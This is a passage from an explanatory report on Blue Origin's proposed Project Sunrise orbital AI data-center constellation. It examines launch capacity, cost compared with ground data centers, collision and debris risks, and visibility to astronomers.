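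The rocket factory would also have to grow. Each launch uses up an upper stage, so 258 launches a year would require a new one every 34 hours. Blue Origin is spending $600 million on an upper-stage factory in Florida. The Next Web's *Blue Origin commits another $600m to its Florida campus* interprets this as a sign that the upper stage is the main constraint on what the company can put into orbit. Boosters should be easier to supply, since Blue Origin designed each one to fly at least 25 times. At 25 flights each, 258 launches a year would wear out about ten boosters.

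But those boosters would have to fly again quickly. The only New Glenn booster that has been reused flew 157 days after its previous flight. At that pace, Blue Origin would need about 111 boosters in rotation to launch 258 times a year. If it could prepare each one in two weeks, it would need ten. SpaceX has flown a Falcon 9 booster twice within about nine days, so a two-week turnaround is possible, at least for a smaller rocket.

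SpaceX made 165 Falcon launches in 2025, according to The News International's *Blue Origin upgrades new Glenn rocket launch infrastructure to take on SpaceX* (2026). No other company has come close to that rate. At Falcon 9's usual maximum of about 17.5 tonnes per launch, those launches could have carried almost 2,900 tonnes. Even if Project Sunrise's satellites weighed just one tonne each, replacing all 51,600 every five years would require launching 10,320 tonnes a year, more than three times as much.

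SpaceX took five years to go from 26 launches a year to 165. If Blue Origin completed the eight New Glenn flights it has planned for 2027 and then increased its launches at the same rate, it would fly about 50 times in 2032. It might grow faster, because it can learn from SpaceX's example and has just raised more than $10 billion. But reaching several flights a week by 2030 would require a much steeper increase, and New Glenn is still grounded.

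### Who else is waiting for New Glenn?

Project Sunrise would have to share the rocket with a long list of other customers:

| Customer | Planned launches | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Leo | 24 under earlier contracts, plus 120 ordered in December 2026 | Earlier contracts from 2027, new order from 2029 |
| Blue Origin's TeraWave | 5,408 satellites, number of launches not announced | From late 2027 |
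| NASA | Cargo and crew landers for the Moon | From early 2027 |
| US military and intelligence agencies | A spy satellite mission and later heavy-lift missions | From late 2027 |
| AST SpaceMobile | Several launches of phone-service satellites | From early 2027 |
| Google | One launch of computing satellites | Early 2029 |
| EnduroSat | Two launches for its satellite customers | First in 2029 |

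Amazon's 144 launches alone would take 12 years under the current license. TeraWave could need nearly as many. Its lower layer would take 132 launches if each satellite weighed a tonne and each rocket carried 40 tonnes. Blue Origin also has a good reason to launch much of TeraWave before Project Sunrise.

Government missions are likely to take priority over Blue Origin's own satellites. New Glenn is due to carry the company's first Blue Moon cargo lander, followed by landers carrying NASA's VIPER rover and vehicles for astronauts. The May explosion delayed the first lander from late summer 2026 to early 2027, and a NASA official said in June that the agency was considering flying it on a different rocket. On the day of the explosion, the US Space Force assigned New Glenn a launch for the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites. That launch could happen as early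 as late 2027 (Machi, 2026, *Blue Origin Wins First NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Task Order*).

These orders could also help Project Sunrise. Revenue from other customers can help pay for pads and factories that the project would also use, and frequent flights would let Blue Origin find and fix faults before risking thousands of its own satellites. But if New Glenn flew 50 times in 2032, most of those flights could already be booked by other customers. GeekRadar expects the launch rate to depend partly on the larger 9×4 and its new launch pad.

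### What Google's launch would test

Google's order, announced on November 19, 2026, is the most similar to Project Sunrise. It is part of Project Suncatcher, Google's research program on running AI in orbit. The rocket would carry several satellites, each with about a rack's worth of computing, into near-continuous sunlight. Reuters says this would let Google test whether solar energy can support intensive computing.

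The flight would give Blue Origin practice delivering computing satellites to the kind of orbit it wants for its own. The company could launch Sunrise satellites before then, but it has not announced a date for any. Google still treats the idea as an experiment. *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026) calls Suncatcher a "long-term moonshot", and the contract covers a single launch.

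The order also suggests how heavy the satellites might be. At 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, a satellite with the 120 kilowatts of a modern AI rack would weigh roughly 4 to 7 tonnes. New Glenn could carry between five and nine of them to a sun-synchronous orbit at 500 km, which fits Google's description of several satellites. Google's satellites may use less than 120 kilowatts, and Blue Origin could choose a smaller design. But if the Sunrise satellites resembled Google's, the five-tonne row of the launch table would apply, and the constellation would take more than 6,000 launches.

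### Could Blue Origin build the satellites, or buy other rockets?

Replacing the constellation every five years would take 10,320 satellites a year, or about 28 a day. SpaceX has reported building more than 70 Starlink satellites a week, about ten a day, after years of expanding production. Amazon designed its main satellite factory in Kirkland, Washington, to make up to five a day. Blue Origin has no comparable experience, and its planned Texas campus is for TeraWave. The Sunrise satellites would also be harder to build than ordinary internet satellites of the same size, because each would need AI chips and large radiators.

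Blue Origin could ease its rocket shortage by buying launches from other companies. It would not need FCC permission to change rockets, but news coverage had reported no plan to do so by early December 2026. The obvious choice would be Starship, which SpaceX is designing to carry more than 100 tonnes and to reuse both stages. SpaceX had launched it 15 times by mid-November, with ten successes, and first used it to deploy working satellites in September. At 100 tonnes per flight, Blue Origin would need 516 launches if each satellite weighed one tonne, or 2,580 if each weighed five. But SpaceX wants Starship for its own internet satellites and for Starmind.

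Amazon's experience suggests that contracts with several launch companies do not guarantee enough rockets. Behind the Black's *Amazon buys ten more launches from SpaceX* quotes the company as saying it had contracted for 102 launches from four providers, including its competitor SpaceX. At the time, Amazon had 180 satellites in orbit, and its FCC license required 1,616 by July 2026.

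## Could orbital computing compete on cost?

At current launch prices, a kilowatt of computing in orbit would cost about three times as much per year as a kilowatt on the ground. With much cheaper launches and satellites, it could cost only 10% to 30% more. Orbital computing would be unlikely to become much cheaper than computing on the ground, because AI chips make up most of the cost of a data center and cost the same in both places. Blue Origin has raised more than $10 billion, partly for Project Sunrise, but news coverage had reported no budget or customer for the constellation by early December 2026.

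### A kilowatt on the ground

Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center typically costs $44 billion to build per gigawatt of server power. Computer hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, or $30,000 per kilowatt. The building, electrical equipment, cooling and land account for the other $14 billion, or $14,000 per kilowatt.

In a separate model of a one-gigawatt US data center, Epoch AI converts such prices to annual costs by multiplying them by 0.24 for servers and 0.13 for the building. These factors spread each price over the asset's life and include the return investors expect. The building has the lower factor because it lasts longer.

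In the same model, electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the servers use 71% of their rated power on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. A kilowatt of servers therefore uses about 7,100 kilowatt-hours a year. Van Berkel's estimates for staff, maintenance, taxes and land add roughly $300.

| Ground cost per kilowatt | Purchase price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computer hardware | $30,000 | $7,200 |
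| Building, electrical equipment, cooling and land | $14,000 | $1,820 |
| Electricity | – | $590 |
| Staff, maintenance and taxes | – | $300 |
| Total | $44,000 | about $9,900 |

Epoch's own total is somewhat lower, at $8,500 a year, even though it includes substations for the grid connection and fiber-optic cables.

Electricity makes up only 6% or 7% of either total, because $30,000 of hardware uses $590 of power a year. If the price of electricity tripled, the total would rise by about 12%. Free sunlight is therefore a weak financial argument for moving computers to orbit. An orbital operator would also avoid paying for the building and most of the other ground costs, but all these savings come to about $2,700 a year. Orbital computing would be cheaper only if the satellite, its launch and its operation cost less than that per year.

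### A kilowatt in orbit

The orbital cost is the sum of the chips, the satellite that carries them, the launch, operations, and the extra capacity needed to make up for failures. Blue Origin has published none of these figures, so the example below uses the following inputs:

- **Chips:** $30,000, the same as on the ground.
- **Satellite without chips:** $22,000. *Crunching the numbers* gives this as the engineer Andrew McCalip's estimate of what Starlink's current satellites cost per kilowatt.
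- **Launch:** 40 kg at $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the lowest price available today.
- **Life:** five years, with the same annual factor of 0.24 as for servers on the ground.
- **Operations:** $500 a year. Turyshev puts an optical ground station at $5 million to $50 million. Twenty of the most expensive ones, shared by half a gigawatt of satellites, would cost nearly $500 a year per kilowatt.
- **Failures:** 5% of chips and 2% of satellites lost each year, which leaves an average of 84% of the computing power working over five years.

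| Orbital cost per kilowatt | Purchase price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computer hardware | $30,000 | $7,200 |
| Satellite | $22,000 | $5,280 |
| Launch | $60,000 | $14,400 |
| Operations and ground stations | – | $500 |
| Extra capacity to make up for failures | – | $5,200 |
| Total | $112,000 | about $32,600 |

This is 3.3 times the ground cost, and it excludes Project Sunrise's share of the TeraWave network's cost. Chips also fail on the ground, and an operator that had to buy replacements for 5% of them each year would spend up to $1,500 more. That makes little difference at today's launch prices, but it could decide which option is cheaper if the two costs were close.

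Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change to the example | Annual cost per working kilowatt |
|---|---|
| No change | $32,600 |
| Launch falls to $200 per kilogram | $17,700 |
| Satellites last ten years | $22,400 |
| Mass falls to 20 kg per kilowatt | $24,000 |
| Nothing fails | $27,400 |
| Satellite falls to $5,000 per kilowatt | $27,700 |
| Launch falls to $200 per kilogram and satellite to $5,000 per kilowatt | $12,900 |

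The launch price matters most. Satellites that lasted ten years would also save a lot, but their chips would be far out of date by the end. As launches get cheaper, failures matter more, because a broken satellite means losing $30,000 worth of chips per kilowatt. With a $5,000 satellite, the annual cost would be $10,600 even if launches were free. If nothing failed, it would be $8,900, about 10% less than on the ground.

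Blue Origin does not publish a price for New Glenn. Press estimates range from about $68 million to $110 million per launch, or $1,900 to $3,100 per kilogram for a 35-tonne load. But Blue Origin would launch its own satellites at cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that SpaceX's profit margin on launches is as high as 75%. At that margin, a rocket that sells for $1,500 per kilogram costs $375 per kilogram to fly, and the example's total would fall to about $19,700, still twice the ground cost. Blue Origin would also lose revenue from other customers by launching its own satellites while New Glenn has more orders than it can fly.

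### Google's $200 threshold

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that orbital computing could become practical if launches to low orbit cost $200 per kilogram or less. They compared the cost of launching a satellite's power supply with the cost of buying electricity on the ground.

The paper's best example is Starlink's V2 mini, which weighs 575 kg, produces an estimated 28 kilowatts and lasts about five years. At $200 per kilogram, launching it costs $115,000, or about $810 per kilowatt per year. At $3,600 per kilogram, the paper's figure for a Falcon 9 launch today, the annual cost per kilowatt is $14,700. US data centers spend between $570 and $3,000 a year on electricity for each kilowatt of computing, so a launch price of $200 per kilogram would bring launch costs into the same range.

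To estimate when that could happen, they looked at SpaceX's past prices, which fell by about 20% each time the total mass it had launched doubled. They started from Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram after about 400 tonnes of launches. Reaching $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes. That is roughly 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year until about 2035. If SpaceX launched about 70% less mass, the price would fall only to about $300. They also estimated Starship's costs directly and got $60 per kilogram or less if SpaceX used each part ten times.

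The threshold depends heavily on the satellite's weight. A V2 mini weighs about 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power, but it carries no AI servers. At 40 kg per kilowatt, launch at $200 per kilogram would cost $1,600 a year for each kilowatt, nearly three times the $590 electricity bill in the ground example. Matching that bill would require a launch price of about $74 per kilogram. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it is not a full economic analysis.

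### Other cost studies

Turyshev asks how much an operator could spend on building and launching a satellite and still match the cost of ground infrastructure, excluding chips. He puts that infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If the satellite weighs 40 kg per kilowatt, the operator could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on construction and launch combined. A Falcon 9 launch alone costs 3.4 to 13.5 times as much. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

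Failures and aging chips make the target harder to reach. Turyshev calculates that losing 10% of satellites a year would raise the cost per unit of computing delivered over five years by 27%, and losing 20% would raise it by 58%. If chips on the ground also became 20% more efficient each year, computing at the 10% loss rate would cost nearly twice as much as it would with no failures and no improvement in ground chips.

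Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* is more favorable, estimating that orbital data centers could match the cost of an optimistic ground scenario if launch cost about $100 per kilogram and servers and cooling systems became modestly lighter. At $50 per kilogram and with much lighter hardware, they might be cheaper.

*Crunching the numbers* uses McCalip's online cost calculator for an even more favorable case. With launch at $500 per kilogram, a satellite producing 70 watts per kilogram, and a construction cost of $5 per watt, a one-gigawatt orbital data center would cost $16.7 billion, 5% more than one on the ground. Both totals must exclude the chips, which alone would cost about $30 billion. The $5 figure is a target from Philip Johnston, the head of Starcloud, and is less than a quarter of McCalip's estimate for current Starlink satellites. An AI satellite could be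 cheaper than a Starlink satellite because it would not need the same expensive communications equipment.

These launch-price targets differ largely because they assume different satellite masses per kilowatt. At 70 watts per kilogram, a satellite needs about 14 kg for each kilowatt, which costs $7,100 to launch at $500 per kilogram. If it needed 40 kg, the launch price would have to fall to about $180 per kilogram to keep the same cost. Project Sunrise's prospects therefore depend as much on satellite mass as on launch price.

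Van Berkel assumes an even lighter satellite, using Elon Musk's claim of 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kg per kilowatt. Launching a gigawatt would then cost $2 billion at $200 per kilogram, compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion he gives for a ground data center. At 40 kg per kilowatt, the launch would cost $8 billion. He considers inference on single satellites promising but estimates that training a leading model across 8,000 satellites would cost at least 100 times as much as on the ground. That estimate assumes laser links of 100 gigabits per second, far slower than TeraWave's planned optical service.

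Boston Consulting Group (2026) expects large orbital data centers to become technically feasible within five to ten years but doubts that they will compete on cost. It puts the current cost premium at 2.5 to 3 times, close to the result of the worked example.

### Forecasts and warnings

In October 2025, Bezos predicted that data centers in orbit would be cheaper than those on Earth within a couple of decades. That forecast is cautious by the industry's standards. Musk has estimated that space will be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. Luke Pearce of the research firm CCS Insight, quoted in RCR Wireless' *A face-off in space*, called Bezos's plan "far more realistic" than Musk's, though he thought Starship's lower cost per launch could give SpaceX the advantage.

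Blue Origin has been less specific about costs than its founder. Its March 2026 application includes no cost estimate, and news coverage of its December funding reported no date by which Limp expected Project Sunrise to be profitable.

Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the competition to build orbital data centers "peak insanity" and wrote that "the economics do not work". He expects decades to pass before such data centers process data from Earth for users on Earth, a timescale close to Bezos's. The two disagree more about whether companies should spend heavily now, and Ray advises expanding on the ground instead.

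Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also called the idea "ridiculous" and said it would not matter at scale this decade. OpenAI has since invested in Blue Origin, which has other businesses, so the investment does not show that Altman has changed his mind.

Satellite Today (2026), citing Reuters, reports that SpaceX similarly warned its investors that its orbital AI plans were unproven and might never become commercially viable. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose risks, and usually do so in broad terms, so the warning is not a prediction of failure, but it is much more cautious than Musk's forecast.

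### Would customers pay more to avoid delays?

Supporters of orbital computing can reply that a cheaper data center on the ground is of little use if it can't get power or a permit. Novaspace (2026), a space consultancy, points to delayed projects, a New York bill to pause data-center approvals, and proposed limits on water use in California. Bain & Company also sees the attraction of orbit as avoiding such constraints, and thinks orbital data centers could begin to scale up in the early 2030s. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* adds that costs on the ground are rising, though Futurum discloses that it does business with many technology companies, including some it discusses.

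The value of an earlier start depends on what customers will pay. If they paid $20,000 a year per kilowatt of computing, an orbital operator with the cheaper launch and satellite in the example would earn $7,100 a year per kilowatt after costs, compared with $10,100 on the ground. Over five years, orbit would earn more if the ground site were delayed by more than about a year and a half. At today's launch prices, the orbital operator would lose $12,600 a year per kilowatt, and no delay on the ground would make orbit worthwhile.

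Delays in connecting to the grid could justify a moderate premium for orbital computing, but not the current one. Orbital data centers would also have to be ready sooner than those on Earth, and Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket is still grounded. Developers on Earth can avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power. Electricity is such a small part of a data center's total cost that they can pay two or three times the grid price and still spend far less than they would in orbit.

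### How might Blue Origin pay?

Blue Origin's plan to raise $10 billion from outside investors became public in July 2026. Fortune's *Bezos’ Blue Origin is raising outside capital for the first time* (2026) linked the plan to competition with SpaceX for NASA contracts. According to Quartz (2026), SpaceX had raised about $86 billion in its stock market listing a few weeks earlier. Quartz also quotes Bezos as saying that Blue Origin finally had "enough visibility into our future" to bring in other investors.

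Investors had asked for more shares than Blue Origin offered by the time it announced the result of the funding round in December. The investment firm Coatue led the round with Bezos, who has now put more than $28 billion into the company, according to The News International. Blue Origin plans to use the money to launch New Glenn more often and to build and deploy TeraWave and Project Sunrise. It has not said how much each will get.

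The whole $10 billion would pay for less than half of Project Sunrise. At the example's current prices, it would buy and launch about 90 megawatts of computing, less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. With the cheaper launch and satellite, it would buy about 230 megawatts. The full constellation would cost between $22 billion and $58 billion if each satellite had 10 kilowatts of computing power, and ten times as much at 100 kilowatts. Blue Origin would have to replace the satellites about every five years.

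Customers could cover much of this cost by buying the chips themselves and paying Blue Origin to launch, power and cool them. At the lower prices, a constellation of 10-kilowatt satellites would then cost Blue Origin about $7 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI have reasons to want more computing capacity, but news coverage of their investments had reported no agreement to use Project Sunrise. The orders from Amazon and Google are for rocket launches. Blue Origin could also sell more shares to raise money. Seattle Flow reports that Limp expects the company to go public eventually.

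## Could 51,600 more satellites operate safely in low Earth orbit?

The lower orbits could probably hold many of these satellites safely, as long as nearly all of them kept working until Blue Origin disposed of them. The higher orbits are much riskier, because a satellite that fails there can no longer avoid collisions and stays in orbit for centuries. Blue Origin has promised to share its satellites' positions and planned maneuvers and to remove each satellite within five years of the end of its life. As of early December 2026, news coverage had not reported a full debris plan.

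### How crowded are these orbits?

More than 15,000 working satellites were in orbit in May 2026, according to *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026), an analysis from Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on space safety. Project Sunrise would more than quadruple that number. NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2026) reports about 50,000 objects large enough to track, including dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments. Roughly 100 million other pieces, about a millimeter across, are too small to track.

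Most working satellites belong to Starlink and fly near or below the bottom of Blue Origin's range. NASA counts only hundreds of ordinary spacecraft between 600 and 1,000 km, including about 20 of its own. The OneWeb internet constellation has roughly 650 satellites at about 1,200 km. If Blue Origin spread its satellites evenly by altitude, it would put about 16,000 between 600 and 1,000 km, more than all the working satellites in orbit today.

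Debris is already common there. A Chinese rocket stage broke up near 800 km in August 2024, and NASA's radar data for 2025 show a new cloud of fragments in that region.

Other companies want the same orbits. Shi and Christensen list Starcloud's 88,000 satellites at 600–850 km and 20,000 from a company called Cowboy Space at 700–1,000 km, all in dawn-dusk orbits. SpaceX's million satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 km, some of them in sun-synchronous orbits. These three plans and Project Sunrise all overlap between 700 and 850 km.

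### How operators avoid collisions

The US Space Force tracks objects with radar and telescopes and calculates their orbits. Operators add more precise positions from navigation receivers on their satellites. Computers then project every orbit several days ahead to find pairs that will pass close to each other.

The projections are never exact. Air drag varies with the Sun's activity, and the predicted position of a piece of debris can be wrong by hundreds of meters after a few days. Operators therefore estimate the probability of a collision. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the objects, the probability is approximately:

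*P* = (*R*² / 2*σ*²) × e^(−*d*² / 2*σ*²)

Here *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, *d* is the predicted distance between them at their closest, and *σ* is the uncertainty in that distance. Suppose *R* is 10 meters and *d* is 500 meters. With an uncertainty of 350 meters, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 7,000. Many operators would move the satellite, because their threshold for acting is 1 in 10,000. If better tracking cut the uncertainty to 100 meters, the probability would fall to about 1 in 54 million, and the satellite could stay where it was.

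A satellite can avoid a collision with a small change in speed if it maneuvers early. A change of one centimeter per second shifts its position along its orbit by about 1.3 km after 12 hours. The operator also has to check that the new path is clear and tell other operators about it, because two satellites that both move without warning could end up closer together.

A rough calculation shows how often Blue Origin would have to do this. It assumes that 20,000 of the 50,000 trackable objects are at altitudes between 500 and 1,800 km, a region of about 928 billion cubic kilometers, and that they pass Sunrise satellites at an average of 10 km per second. Each satellite would then come within 1 km of one of these objects about 21 times a year. The whole constellation would have 1.1 million such approaches a year, or 3,000 a day, not counting those with the other planned constellations.

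A one-tonne satellite with 140 square meters of solar panels would have a collision cross-section of about 100 square meters. Under the same assumptions, the constellation would have about 35 collisions a year if no one maneuvered, though many would damage only a panel.

SpaceX has shown that software can manage this kind of workload. It reported about 144,000 avoidance maneuvers by Starlink satellites in the six months to May 2025, or roughly 40 per satellite per year. SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million, a much lower threshold than most operators use. At Starlink's rate, Project Sunrise would make about two million maneuvers a year. Blue Origin has no comparable experience, and Shi and Christensen warn that safety practices do not automatically scale as a constellation grows.

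### Why satellites cross so fast

The American Astronomical Society warned the FCC that criss-crossing orbits would cause frequent close encounters. This warning fits encounters between Sunrise satellites and other companies' spacecraft, but probably not encounters among the Sunrise satellites themselves. If every Sunrise orbital plane crosses the equator at the same local time and has its own altitude, the orbits would be nested like the rings of a target, with all the satellites traveling in the same direction.

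Other near-polar satellites would approach Sunrise's from different directions. Many satellites that photograph the Earth cross the equator at about 10:30 in the morning. Their orbits would cross Sunrise's at high latitudes. At an altitude of 800 km, the relative speed there would be about 8 km per second if both satellites moved north on the daylight side, and about 12 km per second if one moved north and the other south.

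The worst encounters could be with other data centers. A dawn-dusk satellite can travel north over either the dawn side of the Earth or the dusk side. If Blue Origin chose one direction and a competitor chose the other at the same altitude, their satellites would meet almost head-on near the equator, at nearly 15 km per second. The companies could prevent this by agreeing on one direction and separate altitudes. But Shi and Christensen point out that the coordination required by the FCC and the International Telecommunication Union concerns radio interference and may not address physical crowding, especially when the satellites communicate by laser.

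Altitudes would also be hard to divide up. SpaceX plans shells up to 50 km thick, and a shell that thick would cover the altitudes of six or seven Sunrise planes.

### How one collision can cause others

At 10 km per second, an aluminum ball one centimeter wide has as much kinetic energy as a small car at 36 km per hour, and an object of about 800 grams can completely shatter a one-tonne satellite.

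In 2009, a working Iridium communications satellite and a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided about 790 km above Earth. Published forecasts had shown them passing almost 600 meters apart. The collision produced more than 2,000 pieces large enough to track.

NASA's standard formula for breakups predicts that a collision between two one-tonne satellites would produce about 1,500 pieces larger than 10 cm and almost 80,000 larger than 1 cm. Operators can usually track and avoid the larger pieces, but not most of the smaller ones.

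The fragments would initially stay close to the dawn-dusk plane, then spread. If a fragment were thrown from 1,000 km into an orbit averaging 100 km higher, its orbital plane would no longer turn in step with the Sun and would drift from the dawn-dusk plane by about 17 degrees a year. After about five years, the fragment would cross Sunrise's orbits at nearly a right angle.

If the 80,000 pieces eventually spread evenly between 500 and 1,800 km, they would hit Sunrise satellites about 100 times a year. Most would go through a solar panel, but perhaps seven a year would hit a satellite's body and could disable its thrusters or computer. A disabled satellite cannot avoid other objects, and if something large hits it, the new fragments add to the risk for the other satellites. In 1978 the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais showed that above a certain density, collisions would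 create debris faster than drag removed it. This process, now known as the Kessler syndrome, would take decades or longer.

Estimates for small debris are especially uncertain at Blue Origin's altitudes. NASA's main debris radar can detect pieces as small as 5 to 7 millimeters below 1,000 km, but throughout low orbit it can detect only pieces of 2 to 3 centimeters or larger. No instrument directly measures millimeter-sized pieces between 600 and 1,000 km, although NASA considers debris of that size the most likely to end a mission. NASA and Japan's space agency plan to test a new sensor on a spacecraft tentatively due to launch in September 2027, but the test will go no higher than 450 km.

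### Why altitude matters so much

The thin upper atmosphere slows satellites and eventually brings them down. Its density falls so steeply with height that the time this takes rises from years to millennia within Blue Origin's range. Large solar panels would help after a failure, because a tumbling satellite with 140 square meters of panels per tonne would catch about seven times as much air as an ordinary one of the same mass. The times below are approximate and depend on solar activity:

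| Altitude | Time for drag to remove an ordinary dead satellite | The same with large panels | Speed change needed for disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | A few years | Several months | 130 m/s |
| 800 km | One to three centuries | A few decades | 210 m/s |
| 1,000 km | About 1,000 years | One or two centuries | 260 m/s |
| 1,800 km | Thousands of years | Many centuries | 430 m/s |

The last column assumes a short rocket burn that lowers one side of the orbit deep into the atmosphere. With ordinary chemical thrusters, propellant for this burn would make up about 4% of a satellite's mass at 500 km and 13% at 1,800 km. Electric thrusters use much less propellant but push so weakly that the satellite takes weeks or months to spiral down.

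Since 2024, the FCC has required operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their missions. A working satellite can meet this rule from any of Blue Origin's altitudes if it has enough propellant left. A failed satellite can meet it only if drag brings it down in time, which requires an altitude below about 650 km even with large panels. Nearly nine-tenths of Blue Origin's altitude range is above that.

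The Space Safety Coalition's *Best Practices for Space Operations Sustainability*, an industry guideline, says operators should not leave a dead satellite in an orbit that takes more than five years to decay. Another spacecraft could eventually collect it, but Eutelsat's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026) lists debris removal among practices still being developed. Eutelsat owns OneWeb, whose satellites would orbit near Sunrise's.

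Retired satellites that still work would add traffic at lower altitudes. If Sunrise satellites lasted five years, about 28 a day would descend through the altitudes of the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station, both of which orbit below 500 km. With 0.1 newtons of electric thrust per tonne, each satellite would take about two months to descend from the middle of Blue Origin's altitude range, and roughly 1,700 would be descending at any time.

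### Small risks across a large constellation

US rules mostly set limits for each satellite. Shi and Christensen argue that limits designed this way may not keep a very large constellation safe, even if every satellite complies. They mention three common figures, which the table applies to one full generation of Project Sunrise:

| Risk for one satellite | Expected result for 51,600 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 that disposal fails | 516 satellites stranded |
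| 1 in 1,000 of hitting a large object | 52 collisions |
| 1 in 10,000 of debris injuring or killing someone on the ground | 5 people |

These are upper limits, and a good operator would do much better. The FCC also lets applicants treat the risk of collision with large objects as zero while a satellite can maneuver. Satellites that burn up completely pose almost no danger to people on the ground. But the American Astronomical Society says Blue Origin has not supplied the data to show that any surviving pieces would hit the ground with less than 15 joules of energy, the FCC's usual threshold.

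Stranded satellites are the hardest of these problems to fix later. If 1% of each generation failed before disposal, about 460 satellites per generation would be stuck above 650 km. At today's debris levels, an object large enough to track would hit one of those 460 about every three years. After 50 years and ten generations, there could be 4,000 dead satellites and nearly three such collisions a year. A failure rate of 0.1% would cut these numbers to a tenth, so Blue Origin would need to keep failures well below 1% in the higher orbits.

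### What NASA asked for

NASA filed comments on Project Sunrise in May 2026. *NASA objects to Blue Origin's 51,600 satellites* (Forrester, 2026) quotes them at length, and SatNews also called them an objection. In the quoted passages, NASA is critical but does not ask the FCC to reject the application. It wanted Blue Origin to provide transparency and technical detail to match the constellation's size, and to start working with the agency early and keep doing so. NASA noted that it had sent similar comments about other large constellations.

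NASA welcomed Blue Origin's commitments to share predicted positions and maneuver plans, design the satellites for disposal, and consider ways to reduce their effects on astronomy. But it said the limited technical detail and missing debris plan made it "unclear whether" these measures would be enough to keep spaceflight safe.

SatNews also reports that the altitudes of Blue Origin's satellites directly overlap with human spaceflight paths. But almost all astronauts fly below 500 km, so the overlap would come mainly from satellites on their way up or down.

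NASA's other concern was that the range of altitudes and the vague orbital details could affect when rockets can launch. The constellation's geometry suggests this would be manageable, because the satellites would form a thin sheet above the line between day and night, with about one satellite for every 1,200 square kilometers. Rockets that stay below 500 km would never reach the sheet, and many others would climb past the satellites' altitudes without crossing it.

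A rocket that crossed the sheet would usually pass within 25 km of at least one satellite. The Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules let companies either stay 25 km from every working uncrewed satellite or show that the chance of hitting one is no more than 1 in 100,000. The chance would be roughly 1 in 500,000 for a single crossing. Companies could therefore still launch, but they would need accurate satellite positions, so the vague orbital details matter.

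Under a 2021 agreement with NASA, SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites out of the way when they approach NASA spacecraft. A similar agreement with Blue Origin would address part of NASA's concern, but it would not help with satellites that Blue Origin could no longer control.

### What Blue Origin has promised

SpaceNews reported that Blue Origin told the FCC it would follow debris guidelines and bring its satellites down within five years of the end of their lives. The FCC already requires operators to meet that five-year limit. According to the American Astronomical Society, the company plans to dispose of the satellites by re-entry and discusses making its collision-avoidance system compatible with other operators' systems. The society complains that Blue Origin does not support its assurances with details, such as how much debris it expects the satellites to encounter.

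A full debris report would supply many of those details. For example, the *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)* for Reflect Orbital, a company that wants to reflect sunlight to Earth with mirrors in orbit, has to state whether there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that small debris will leave a satellite out of control and impossible to dispose of. That chance must be calculated with NASA's software or a more detailed model. For 51,600 satellites, the limit would allow another 516 to be stranded.

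The calculation depends on the satellite's size, mass and orbit, so Blue Origin cannot give a final answer until it finishes the design, but it could publish results for a range of possible designs. By early December, news outlets had not reported a reply to NASA or a full debris plan.

Secure World Foundation's *SWF publishes three FCC filings addressing recent applications for orbital data centers* (2026) proposes that the FCC approve such constellations in phases. The operator would have to show that its satellites were operating safely before adding more, and the FCC would defer or deny waivers until it had enough technical information to assess the risk at full scale.

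Project Sunrise's first phase could be limited to orbits below about 650 km. Planes 5 to 10 km apart, with 1,000 satellites in each, would fit 15,000 to 30,000 satellites there. Even two New Glenn launches a week could sustain only about 20,800 one-tonne satellites, so Blue Origin could launch for years before the limit slowed it. Satellites at these altitudes would spend more time in the Earth's shadow than higher ones, but their chips would receive less radiation. Blue Origin would still have to agree with SpaceX and Starcloud on who uses which altitudes, because both plan to use part of the same region.

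## What would the constellation do to astronomy and the atmosphere?

Project Sunrise would put thousands of bright satellites in the evening and morning sky, especially in winter and near the poles, unless Blue Origin made them much dimmer than existing satellites of similar size. Most large observatories would still have a few hours around midnight clear of them. Satellites and rocket stages burning up would add roughly as much material to the upper atmosphere each year as meteoroids do, and it would contain far more aluminum. Scientists do not yet know how much that would affect the ozone layer or the climate.

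### When the satellites would be visible

On May 19, 2026, the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny the application, or at least to wait for an independently verified study of the effects on optical, infrared and radio astronomy. A sunlit satellite spoils an image when the sky behind it is dark. Most satellites in low orbit enter the Earth's shadow within a few hours of sunset. Sunrise satellites would be in sunlight more than 99% of the time, according to the society, and would be visible all night from many observatories.

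The 99% figure is about right for the higher orbits, though satellites at 500 km would spend about 5% of the year in shadow. But a sunlit satellite is visible only when it is above the horizon. Dawn-dusk satellites stay close to the line between day and night, and an observatory moves away from that line until midnight. At 30 degrees from the equator, the latitude of several large observatories in Chile, satellites at 1,000 km would set by about 9 p.m. solar time and those at 1,800 km by about 10 p.m. Satellites would start to rise again at about 2 a.m.

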